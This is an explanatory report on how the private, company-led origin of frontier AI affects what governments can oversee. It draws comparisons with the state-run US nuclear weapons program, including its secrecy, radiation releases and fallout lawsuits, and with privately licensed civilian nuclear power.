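# How the private origin of frontier AI shapes what oversight is possible

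## Who builds frontier AI and why its origin could matter

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models learn from very large amounts of data and can then write, program, answer questions and operate a computer across many subjects. Companies build almost all of them, with private money. Nuclear weapons began as a project that the US government owned and ran, and several later technologies were developed by a mix of universities, public agencies and firms. Where a technology begins could affect how much outsiders know about it, who can order its makers to change how they work, how well they guard it, and whether anybody catches a dangerous fault in time. War, the market or the physics of the technology could also matter more than its origin.

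The term "frontier AI" is recent. The UK government defined it for the AI safety summit it hosted in 2023 as general-purpose models that handle many kinds of task at least as well as the best models of the day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had expert advisers from more than 30 countries and international organizations, uses it for particularly capable general-purpose AI. Both definitions are relative, so a model leaves the frontier when better ones appear. Lawmakers need a firmer definition, and they have chosen different names. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a US executive order used "dual-use foundation models" and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". These terms are not synonyms, but they address the same problem.

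### The companies and their money

The research group Epoch AI keeps a list of notable models, which its staff select for state-of-the-art performance, historical significance or frequent citation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, uses that list to show who made the 95 notable models of 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6%. Companies and universities made five together, universities made one alone, and other bodies made two. OpenAI led with 19, ahead of Google with 12, the Chinese company Alibaba with 11 and Anthropic with seven. The list shows well enough who is at the frontier, though it is selective and a poor guide to how many people work on AI. Governments rarely appear in such counts. In 2023, companies built 51 notable models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero (2024) in *AI and the A-bomb*.

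Private investment in US AI companies reached $285.9 billion in 2025, out of $344.7 billion worldwide, according to Stanford HAI. It estimates that US federal agencies put about $20.4 billion into AI through grants, contracts and other agreements from 2013 to 2024, a fourteenth of what private investors supplied in 2025 alone. In 2024, the agencies spent about $5.9 billion, while private investment was near $110 billion, judging by its 160% growth the following year. The private figures understate what companies spend because they count financing rounds and leave out what firms like Google spend from their own revenue.

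The public money also went to different work. The largest funders by 2024 were the health department and the National Science Foundation, and most of the money went to research grants, with a median of about $304,000. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in AI contracts over the same twelve years, excluding grants.

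The private sector's share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Government and academic laboratories ran many of the leading early machines, including the Summit supercomputer. Public capacity has kept growing, by 1.8 times a year, but private capacity grew by 2.7 times a year. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the AI computing power that Epoch AI tracks. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a 2023 UK government paper, said that the few companies with the necessary resources would probably build the next frontier models.

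The leading Chinese developers are also companies. Besides Alibaba, the 2025 count includes DeepSeek, ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai. Chinese developers as a whole released 30 notable models, compared with 50 from American developers. Part of their income comes from customers. An October 2026 study listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* examines how China's six leading AI firms earn money through consumer apps, access to their models, and work for businesses and government. Together, the six bring in about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

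Private investment figures understate the state's role in Chinese AI. China's $12.4 billion of private investment in 2025 excludes government guidance funds, which officials set up both to earn a return and to advance national priorities. Stanford HAI reports that these funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. China has also had government-sponsored laboratories such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, whose support for training large models *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) describes as unrivaled. "Private origin" therefore describes American frontier AI better than Chinese frontier AI.

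### From public grants to company clusters

Much of the science behind these models began in universities with public funding. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency for basic research, has funded AI work since the 1960s, when its grantees developed tools to detect edges and simple shapes in images, according to NSF's *Building the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*. Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* reports that in the late 1970s and early 1980s, NSF and the Office of Naval Research funded projects by James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton on neural networks, the layered, brain-inspired programs on which current models rest. NSF also supported John Hopfield, whose 1982 paper on neural networks helped win him a Nobel Prize in 2024, shared with Hinton. It funded Andrew Barto's research on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from reward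 and penalty, according to NSF's *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award*. In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and her team launched ImageNet, a public database of more than three million labeled pictures, with the help of an NSF award for young faculty. NSF is praising its own record, and a grant does not prove that the work would have failed without it, but the grants do show that the private stage of AI came after decades of publicly funded research.

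Around 2012, academic teams still produced most state-of-the-art models, according to *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024), which traces 173 notable language and vision models. Models with more parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, tended to perform better, but they needed more chips. From 2017, teams made up only of company researchers dominated large-scale training, and in 2022 they accounted for about 81% of it, according to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Universities lacked the funds and often the engineers who can run thousands of chips as one machine. The gap has kept widening. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the computing used to train notable models doubles about every five months, while a typical academic in a 2024 survey could use about four graphics processors at a time and 85% of respondents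 had no budget for cloud computing. A federal pilot program that lends out computing time supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years.

The companies' lead also reinforces itself. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a loop in which computing power yields better models, better models attract customers, and the revenue pays for more hardware. Academic groups outside the loop can still study smaller models and efficient methods, but they may be unable to reproduce or challenge a company's claims about its best system. The move into industry therefore left fewer independent experts for regulators to consult.

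### Three arrangements

A technology can develop in a state program, a corporate laboratory or a hybrid arrangement. In a **state program**, a government owns, funds and directs the project, even where contractors do the work. The US nuclear weapons program is the standard example. In a **corporate laboratory**, a company owns and funds the research and decides what to build and publish. In a **hybrid arrangement**, the state and companies share development through licenses, grants, contracts or part-ownership.

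By these definitions, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build their models in corporate laboratories, though the industry also receives government money. Stanford HAI estimates that US agencies spent $810 million on AI contracts and similar agreements in 2024, with the Department of Defense accounting for about 74%. Companies are also building what many governments now call national AI infrastructure. OpenAI, for example, has such partnerships in countries including the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and India. A company that sells a finished model to a ministry remains a corporate laboratory, but the arrangement becomes a hybrid one if a license, development contract or shareholding gives the state a say in what the company builds. This can happen without a change of owner.

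### Four points of comparison

In a state program, officials classify information under law, while in a company, managers decide what to keep secret, usually for commercial reasons, though they may also fear misuse. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training time of several of their largest systems.

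State and private developers of AI answer to different people. The head of a state program answers to ministers or a president and through them, at least on paper, to a legislature. The head of a company answers to a board and investors, and to courts and regulators where the law gives them authority. The state arrangement is not always more democratic. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of research on national control over AI, Tran (2026) notes that the public does not ordinarily elect the people who govern large technology firms, but adds that a government's formal authority does not by itself justify a particular use of it.

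Security means protecting the technology from theft. For AI, this mainly means protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Reactors, centrifuges and fuel are bulky, and Klyman and Piliero point out that their movement across borders is fairly easy to notice, but weights are just a computer file. A state can protect a secret project with guards, clearances and criminal penalties, while a company has to pay for most of its own protection and serve customers at the same time.

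Whether a company or a state builds frontier AI could also affect safety culture, the habits and incentives that decide whether an organization notices, reports and fixes hazards. Bengio and colleagues warn that commercial competition can push companies to put speed ahead of risk management. Developers also bear only part of the losses if their systems do harm. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such efforts remain voluntary. A state program does not face commercial competition, but a war or a rival power may still pressure it to move fast, and secrecy can keep a worried engineer from consulting anyone outside.

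### Command, consent, contract and law

An oversight lever is a legal or practical means by which outsiders can learn about, constrain or stop what a developer does. Examples include a rule that companies must publish their safety plans, a clause in a purchase contract, and a test that government scientists run before a release. Levers vary greatly in reach. A disclosure rule, for instance, may help outsiders learn a lot without letting them stop anything.

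A government that runs its own AI program controls it as owner and employer. It can order a test, move a team, restrict a result or close the project, and staff who refuse can lose their jobs. Legislators, judges and citizens still need ways to oversee and influence a state program, and the government can make this harder by classifying information they need.

A government needs consent, a contract or a law to oversee a private developer. A company can quickly agree to let officials examine a model, but it can also withdraw its consent. A contract binds the company only to terms it accepted, and a company with ample private funding can decline the contract. A law can bind unwilling companies, but it takes time and votes to pass and can be challenged in court. Presidential orders are faster than laws but easier to undo. President Biden's 2023 executive order included reporting requirements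 for advanced models, and the Trump administration revoked it in early 2025.

Legal power also does not guarantee practical control. Tran observes that a regulator may have strong powers but too few qualified staff to use them, and a government may have full jurisdiction over a service but no workable way to change its supplier. Knowledge has also shifted toward industry. By Stanford HAI's count, industry's share of witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI rose from 13% in the 2017–18 Congress to 37% in the Congress that began in 2025, while government's share fell from 35% to 10%.

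How much private origin weakens a government's control over AI is debatable. Klyman and Piliero stress that AI development spans tens of firms and several countries, and that governments lack a monopoly on the chips, talent and know-how. But they also regard computing power as something governments can control, and five American companies now own most of the world's AI hardware. Washington may therefore have ways to control AI that other governments lack.

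### What a few cases can show

A few chosen cases cannot separate the effect of origin from the effects of era, country and kind of hazard. The US government built the atomic bomb as a weapon during a war in the 1940s, while companies build frontier AI in the 2020s to sell it. If the two differ in secrecy, the cause could be ownership, the war, or the difference between a bomb and a product with many uses. The effect of country is also hard to isolate, because American law and politics shaped most of the cases that historians have documented well. The kind of hazard can also influence who owns a technology, since states tend to own the technologies that only states would buy.

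*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and responds to a related objection. Critics say the two domains differ too much because AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, private developers do much of the research, and experts disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, warnings and a wider range of proposals, and because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. This is a good defense of using history as a source of ideas, but it does not support claims that private ownership caused a given outcome.

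Case studies can show step by step how an oversight measure worked or failed, and a single counterexample can refute a general claim. For example, one state program that lost its secrets refutes the claim that public ownership guarantees security. Comparisons are stronger when different owners handled related technology in the same country, as with nuclear fission for weapons and for electricity, because fewer other differences remain. Tran treats a gap in the evidence as leaving a question open. This rule is especially useful for hazards, because an organization that never recorded its accidents will look safer than one that did.

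## The US nuclear weapons program, built and run by the state

The US government has declassified much of the early record of its nuclear weapons program, including the wartime project's 36-volume internal history. Historians can therefore compare what officials told Congress and the public at the time with what they did.

### Army command and private contractors

The Army Corps of Engineers took over the bomb project on August 13, 1942, and set up the Manhattan Engineer District to run it, which gave the Manhattan Project its name. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025), the project employed an estimated 500,000 to 600,000 people, mainly at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Hanford in Washington State and Los Alamos in New Mexico. Some historians count more than 200 sites, including universities and company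 plants.

Private companies and a university did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the plutonium plants at Hanford for a fee of one dollar above its costs. Union Carbide ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge, and the University of California managed Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. But the government kept ownership of the plants and laboratories, and General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, set its pace and priorities. The government could also use its war powers to take land, and in early 1943 it told about 1,500 people around Hanford that it had acquired theirs, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*.

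Groves and his staff had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the history *The Manhattan Project*. They put hundreds of millions of dollars into unproven processes. They fixed the designs of the production plants before research was finished and skipped the pilot plants that manufacturers normally use to test a process. This caused repeated shutdowns during trial runs, but the army had a working bomb within three years. Groves could take such risks because White House backing guaranteed his funding and secrecy spared him most of the political arguments that large public projects face in peacetime.

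### Money that Congress did not know it was spending

Congress controls federal spending, so its members should have had a say over the project. But at first, officials paid for it with money that Congress had voted for broader purposes. In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson (1945) named two sources, the Corps of Engineers' budget and a fund for "Expediting Production".

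By 1944 officials wanted more money than they could divert, so they asked a few congressional leaders to hide $800 million in a military spending bill under the same bland heading. New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson said in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that only seven or eight lawmakers knew what the money was for. She searched the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the item.

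Some members of Congress grew suspicious anyway. The sites employed about 120,000 people by early 1945, and constituents were passing on rumors of waste. A Senate committee under Harry Truman decided to visit the Hanford works, but the War Department refused. Secretary of War Henry Stimson persuaded Truman to drop the inquiry, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee that funded the army, also asked to inspect a site, but Patterson talked him out of it.

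In February 1945 Patterson told another House subcommittee, in closed session, that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far. He declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee did not object. But Engel told Patterson that he had a duty to find out what the department was buying with public money, and that he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson replied that he did not know the nature of the project, and advised Stimson to show Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he expected to satisfy Engel for a while. Engel eventually toured Oak Ridge with a few colleagues.

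Congress kept its formal power over the budget throughout, but almost no member knew enough to use it. Groves also limited what his own workforce knew. According to the Nuclear Museum, supervisors told workers only what they needed to know for their jobs, and nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific director of Los Alamos, insisted on an exception there, a weekly colloquium where senior scientists could discuss the whole problem. Many other employees learned what they had been making when they heard radio reports about Hiroshima.

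### Secret from the moment of creation

After the war, Congress had to decide who would control the technology. Senator Brien McMahon, working with atomic scientists, proposed to exclude the military. Groves persuaded Senator Arthur Vandenberg to add a military liaison committee, which could make recommendations but had no final authority, according to the Nuclear Museum. President Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on August 1. It put a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of everything the army had built. The commission became the sole owner of the country's fissionable material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Congress also revoked private patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for making such material, and promised compensation.

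The same act created Restricted Data, a category covering all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing fissionable material, or on using that material to generate power, except what the commission decided it could safely publish. According to *Security Classification of Information*, this was the first US statute to establish a program for restricting the spread of information. Most government secrets begin when an official classifies a document, but Restricted Data is secret from its creation, whoever creates it. Anyone who disclosed it with reason to believe that doing so would harm the United States or help a foreign country faced up to ten years in prison, and anyone who intended such harm could face life imprisonment or death.

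The press lawyer James Goodale explained in *'Born Classified'* (1979) that, in a case against a publisher, the government did not have to show that it had ever classified the information, or that anyone had leaked or taken it. It only had to show that the information fit the definition and that the publisher had the knowledge the law specified.

Goodale was writing about a case then before a federal court. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. In February 1979 the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the weapons program, and asked it to check the technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

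Judge Robert Warren barred publication on March 26. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists. But it contained concepts that he could not find in public sources, and he thought they could help a medium-size country avoid dead ends. He relied partly on written testimony from the physicist Hans Bethe that scientists outside the weapons programs did not know the design. Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but that a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing publication could help bring about a nuclear war, which would be irreversible.

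Warren also had to explain why the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 did not decide his. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren answered that the earlier documents were historical, that the government had shown little harm beyond embarrassment, and, most importantly, that Congress had passed a specific law on nuclear data.

The order also made the case hard to discuss. Erwin Knoll, the magazine's editor, told Minnesota Public Radio (MPR, 1979) that he could not describe the article's contents or confirm or deny what others published. The magazine later asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that new publications had put the key concepts in the public domain (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, second opinion, U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). Other newspapers then printed the information,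 and the government gave up. *The Progressive* published the article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

No appeals court has decided whether Congress can make a private citizen's own work secret, so the legal basis for applying Restricted Data rules to private authors remains uncertain. The government silenced one publisher for about six months but could not stop others from finding and printing the same facts.

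### One commission with several jobs

The Atomic Energy Commission owned the plants, built the bombs, paid for research, encouraged new uses of atomic energy and set the safety rules for all of it. Contractors had to accept frequent inspections, but the inspectors worked for the same commission that had to meet the president's yearly production targets. An inspector who stopped a dangerous process would therefore slow the commission's main task.

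Congress gave itself more information than it had received during the war by setting up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five members from each chamber could belong to the same party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and the committee could compel witnesses to testify. But all bills on atomic energy also went to it, so other committees had little reason to learn the subject. The committee lasted until 1977 and did much to encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy, according to Stanford University's *Joint Committee on Atomic Energy*. The program's main overseers in Congress were therefore also among its promoters. Congress abolished the commission in 1974, after its double role as promoter and regulator had become a problem in licensing power reactors.

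### Releases, experiments and fallout

In December 1949, operators at Hanford deliberately released radioactive material into the air in a test called the Green Run. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments' *ACHRE Report*, the Air Force wanted to practice detecting Soviet nuclear activity from a distance. Operators dissolved uranium fuel that had cooled for about 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more, so it still held much more radioactive iodine. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors, found that the plant intentionally relaxed some safety procedures and released almost 28,000 curies in all.

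About 8,000 curies of the total were iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland, according to the National Park Service. A later reanalysis estimated the iodine-131 release at about 11,000 curies, give or take 3,000. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power plant released about 15 curies of it. Monitoring staff measured contamination on vegetation in the nearby town of Kennewick at 600 times the tolerable level. The test also went badly as an experiment, because rain brought radioactive material down on Spokane and Walla Walla, the wind kept changing, and the scientists lost track of the cloud.

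Nobody told the residents about the Green Run. According to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, it became public in February 1986, when the Department of Energy answered activists' requests by releasing 19,000 pages on Hanford's early operations, and reporters and citizens found references to it there.

President Clinton had appointed that committee in 1994 after reports about old medical experiments, including injections of plutonium into hospital patients who did not know about them. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 human radiation experiments that the federal government sponsored between 1944 and 1974, as well as several hundred intentional releases. Most of the experiments used small tracer doses and probably caused no physical harm. But in some studies of children, the doses raised the lifetime risk of thyroid cancer by more than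 doctors would now accept, and several patients in other studies died soon after receiving large doses. The committee could find only fragmentary records for most of the experiments.

Uranium miners suffered much worse harm. At least several hundred died of lung cancer after working in underground mines where radon far exceeded levels known to be hazardous. The government was studying these men while they mined uranium for its weapons, but it did not require mine owners to ventilate the mines and did not adequately warn the miners.

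The committee found that officials kept information about human experiments secret because they feared embarrassment, lawsuits and a public reaction that could endanger their programs. It judged that the secrecy and the later failures to be honest probably did more damage than the radiation, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). State ownership does not explain every abuse. Doctors of the 1940s and 1950s commonly used patients in research without their consent, and the commission advertised its program of supplying radioactive materials to researchers. Ownership had more effect on how long the facts stayed hidden, because the agencies that ran the secret work also controlled the files.

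The open-air bomb tests exposed far more people. Between 1951 and 1962, the commission exploded more than a hundred bombs above the Nevada desert, and wind carried fallout over towns in Nevada, Utah and Arizona. The National Cancer Institute estimated in 1997 that iodine from these tests would cause between about 11,000 and 212,000 additional thyroid cancers in the United States. The range is wide because the government measured so little at the time. A federal trial judge later found that officials had chosen not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern".

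### Why fallout victims lost in court

That judge was hearing *Allen v. United States*, in which nearly 1,200 people sued over some 500 deaths and injuries. He tried 24 sample claims and in 1984 ruled against the government on nine. An appeals court reversed all nine rulings in 1987, without deciding whether the government had been careless or whether fallout had caused the cancers.

Under sovereign immunity, nobody can sue the federal government unless Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence suits by treating the government much as the law treats a private person. But it keeps immunity for any "discretionary function", meaning a decision that the law leaves to an official's judgment, even if the official abuses that judgment. The trial judge thought this exception covered the high-level decision to test bombs but not the everyday work of measuring fallout and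 warning residents. Shortly after he ruled, the Supreme Court rejected that distinction in a case about aircraft inspections.

Logan (1987) applied the new ruling in *Allen v. United States*. Congress had told the commission to protect public health but left it to decide how. The commission's safety plans were therefore matters of judgment, and the plaintiffs could not show that test staff had ignored any specific instruction. Logan accepted that the government could probably have made better plans, and that immunity could leave people without compensation for injuries that a private company would have to pay for. A concurring judge remarked that the rule that "the king can do no wrong" had survived the American Revolution.

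Under the decision, the less precisely Congress or an agency spelled out the agency's safety duties, the harder it was to sue over them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988, according to the Climate Change and Public Health Law Site's *Atomic Fallout Cases*. Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Begay v. United States* (1985) shows that uranium miners had already lost on the same ground. Immunity had limits, however, and Judge Norris refused to dismiss a suit by 220 former Nevada test site workers at an early stage. In *McKay v. United States* (1983), according to Environmental Law Reporter, the court ruled that the government and two contractors could be liable for contaminated land near the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado.

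Congress eventually provided the compensation that the courts would not. The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990 included an apology and offered $50,000 to people who had lived downwind of the tests, $75,000 to test participants and $100,000 to uranium miners. Downwind claimants had to show that they had lived in a listed area and had a listed disease, but not that fallout caused it. The 1995 committee recommended easier terms for miners, and Congress loosened the rules in 2000. It let the program lapse in 2024, then revived it in 2025 and raised the payment for downwind residents to $100,000. The first payments came almost three decades after the last Nevada test covered by the lawsuit, and many of the people harmed had died by then.

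### Guards, investigators and spies

The wartime project had the army's protection, its own counterintelligence agents and the threat of prosecution for espionage, which gave it security that no private company could match. One agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years to watch suspects. Investigators handled more than 1,500 cases of leaked information, as well as about 100 cases of suspected espionage and about 200 of suspected sabotage (Aftergood, 2014, *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"*). Most leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943, agents were alarmed when Protestant ministers mentioned uranium-235 in their sermons, but they traced the reference to a harmless Bible college pamphlet.

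The project's internal history, written in 1944, expressed confidence that quick action had kept spies from passing on any substantial amount of information. Aftergood (2014) notes in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that this was wrong. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked on the design of the plutonium bomb at Los Alamos and gave it to Soviet intelligence. Theodore Hall, a teenage American physicist, independently passed on information about the same design. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied sketches of parts. Fuchs confessed in 1950 and went to prison, as did Greenglass. The government never charged Hall because the main evidence came from decoded Soviet messages that it wanted to keep secret.

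The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, on August 29, 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. Soviet scientists could have built a bomb without spies, and historians often estimate that espionage saved them a year or two. Groves's compartments gave little protection against Fuchs, who needed to know the design to do his job. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this history that even if AI projects had security like that of Los Alamos, key ideas would leak and rival teams would stay close behind.

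Strict security could also discourage dissent inside the program. In 1954 the commission withdrew Oppenheimer's clearance after a hearing that examined his past communist associations and his opposition to a crash program for the hydrogen bomb. Other scientists who disagreed with official policy could see that they risked losing their clearances too.

### Accidents and outside inspectors

Los Alamos stopped doing one kind of dangerous experiment by hand only after it had killed two scientists. In August 1945 Harry Daghlian was stacking metal bricks around a plutonium core to find out how close it was to a chain reaction. He dropped a brick onto it, received a fatal dose of radiation and died 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was demonstrating a similar experiment on the same core, using a screwdriver to hold a metal shell slightly open above it. The screwdriver slipped, and he died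 nine days later. The laboratory then moved such work to remote control. A serious review after the first death could have prevented the second.

The conflict between production and safety lasted long after the war. Rocky Flats, near Denver, made the plutonium cores of American weapons and had serious plutonium fires in 1957 and 1969. The Department of Energy owned the plant and hired Rockwell International to run it. For years the department maintained that federal hazardous-waste law did not apply to its weapons plants, until a court in Tennessee ruled against it in 1984. On June 6, 1989, agents of the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided Rocky Flats to look for evidence of environmental crimes. Rockwell pleaded guilty in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. Prosecutors did not charge any individual or the department.

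Congress had already created an outside check on the department in 1988, the five-member Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board can inspect weapons plants, demand information and recommend changes, and the secretary of energy must publicly accept or reject each recommendation. The board cannot fine anyone or close a plant, so it depends mainly on expertise and publicity. Congress and the president could have ordered an outside check at any time, but even this limited one came 42 years after the Atomic Energy Act.

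### What the program did well

The program has never had an accidental nuclear explosion, an important success given that the Defense Department counted 32 serious accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. When bombers crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the conventional explosives in their bombs scattered plutonium over the ground and ice, but no chain reaction followed.

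Engineering explains part of this record. Designers at the weapons laboratories made bombs "one-point safe", meaning that if the explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. In the 1960s the government began to install electronic locks that keep a weapon from working without a code. Later designs added switches that block stray electricity, and components that fail harmlessly in a fire. Luck also played a part. In 1961 a bomber broke apart over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, and a weapons engineer who later reviewed the accident concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding.

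One benefit of state control was direct presidential authority over the weapons, which a market could not have provided. Under the 1946 act, the commission could produce bombs only with the president's express consent, renewed at least once a year, and the armed forces received weapons only when the president directed it. The president could also order a change to every weapon in the arsenal without negotiating with a private owner. No company has ever owned a nuclear arsenal, so it is unknown whether a private owner would have done worse.

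The American state also investigated itself, though late. Clinton ordered federal agencies to give the 1994 committee whatever documents it needed, including those still secret, and the committee published findings damaging to the government.

### The Soviet contrast

The Soviet Union signed the international convention banning biological weapons in 1972 and then expanded its work on them. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise while its institutes developed germs for use in war. The military also kept its own laboratories, and one in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air on April 2, 1979.

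At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB removed hospital records. The government repeated the story abroad for more than a decade, and Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists in 1988. Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, acknowledged as president of Russia in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

American officials had concealed the Green Run for 36 years, compared with 13 in the Soviet case. The two governments differed more in what citizens could do about such secrets. Americans could request documents, publish what they found, sue, even if they lost, and press Congress for money. Soviet families could do none of this safely, and the official admission came only after the Soviet state had collapsed.

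Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, then led a team to the city to investigate. The team mapped where the victims had been on the day of the release and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that extended about four kilometers downwind of the military laboratory. Two local pathologists had preserved the medical evidence by hiding their autopsy notes and tissue samples from the KGB.

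## Civilian nuclear power, a state technology licensed to companies

Congress ended the government's monopoly on nuclear reactors in 1954, mostly for foreign policy reasons. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in civilian reactors, and they wanted to show that atomic energy could do good as well as harm. Forecasts showed no urgent need for nuclear electricity.

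The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own and run reactors under license from the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave them access to much of the technical data that the 1946 act had withheld. The commission still owned the fuel and lent it to operators until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. The government could therefore set conditions before any private plant existed, whereas American AI companies did not depend on the state in this way when they began.

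### Licenses and a cap on liability

A company needed the commission's approval twice. It first applied for a construction permit, which required "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run at that site without undue risk to the public. After building the plant, it applied for a license to load fuel and start up. A panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, reviewed each application. Officials chose two steps because nobody yet knew enough to settle every safety question in advance, but this meant a company could spend heavily on a plant before the commission had resolved its doubts.

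Few utilities were quick to apply. The commission offered them subsidies, research in its own laboratories and seven years of free fuel use, and by August 1955 five companies or groups of companies had announced plans. Democrats in Congress thought progress was too slow and proposed that the government build six pilot plants itself. Their bill narrowly failed in 1956, so the United States came close to a larger program of state-owned reactors.

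Fear of a ruinous accident also held companies back. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that the worst case could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage, while private insurers would cover only $60 million. Congress responded that year with the Price-Anderson Act, which required each operator of a large reactor to buy the $60 million of insurance, committed the government to pay up to $500 million more, and capped total liability for an accident at $560 million.

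Congress later replaced most of the government's share with an industry-funded pool. Each plant site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool and a possible 5% surcharge, about $16.3 billion would be available in total, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Congress would have to decide whether to pay for any damage above that. Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the pool and still have the old $560 million limit.

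Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares owners part of the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, in which three reactors released radiation, caused the public more than $90 billion in damage. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters answer that victims get a sure source of money, since owners must give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release. People living downwind of the Nevada bomb tests had nothing comparable. Even with that protection, they would have had to prove that radiation caused their illness, as people who sued over Three Mile Island found when courts rejected their health claims. The largest payout so far, about $71 million in claims and legal costs, came from Three Mile Island, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and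 Disaster Relief*.

### Why Congress split the commission

The 1954 act made the commission responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power, on top of its weapons work. Its members worried openly about overregulation, and one of them, Willard Libby, warned in 1955 that the technology might be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

A dispute over a reactor on Lake Erie soon showed the conflict. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more fuel than it uses. The advisory committee had reservations, but the commission granted the permit. Labor unions sued, and the Supreme Court sided with the commission in 1961. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the reactor's coolant and some of its fuel melted, though nobody was hurt.

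Doubts about the commission grew as utilities ordered more and larger plants. At long public hearings on emergency cooling systems in 1972 and 1973, some of the commission's experts testified that managers had dismissed their concerns. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. It moved weapons and reactor development to a new energy agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

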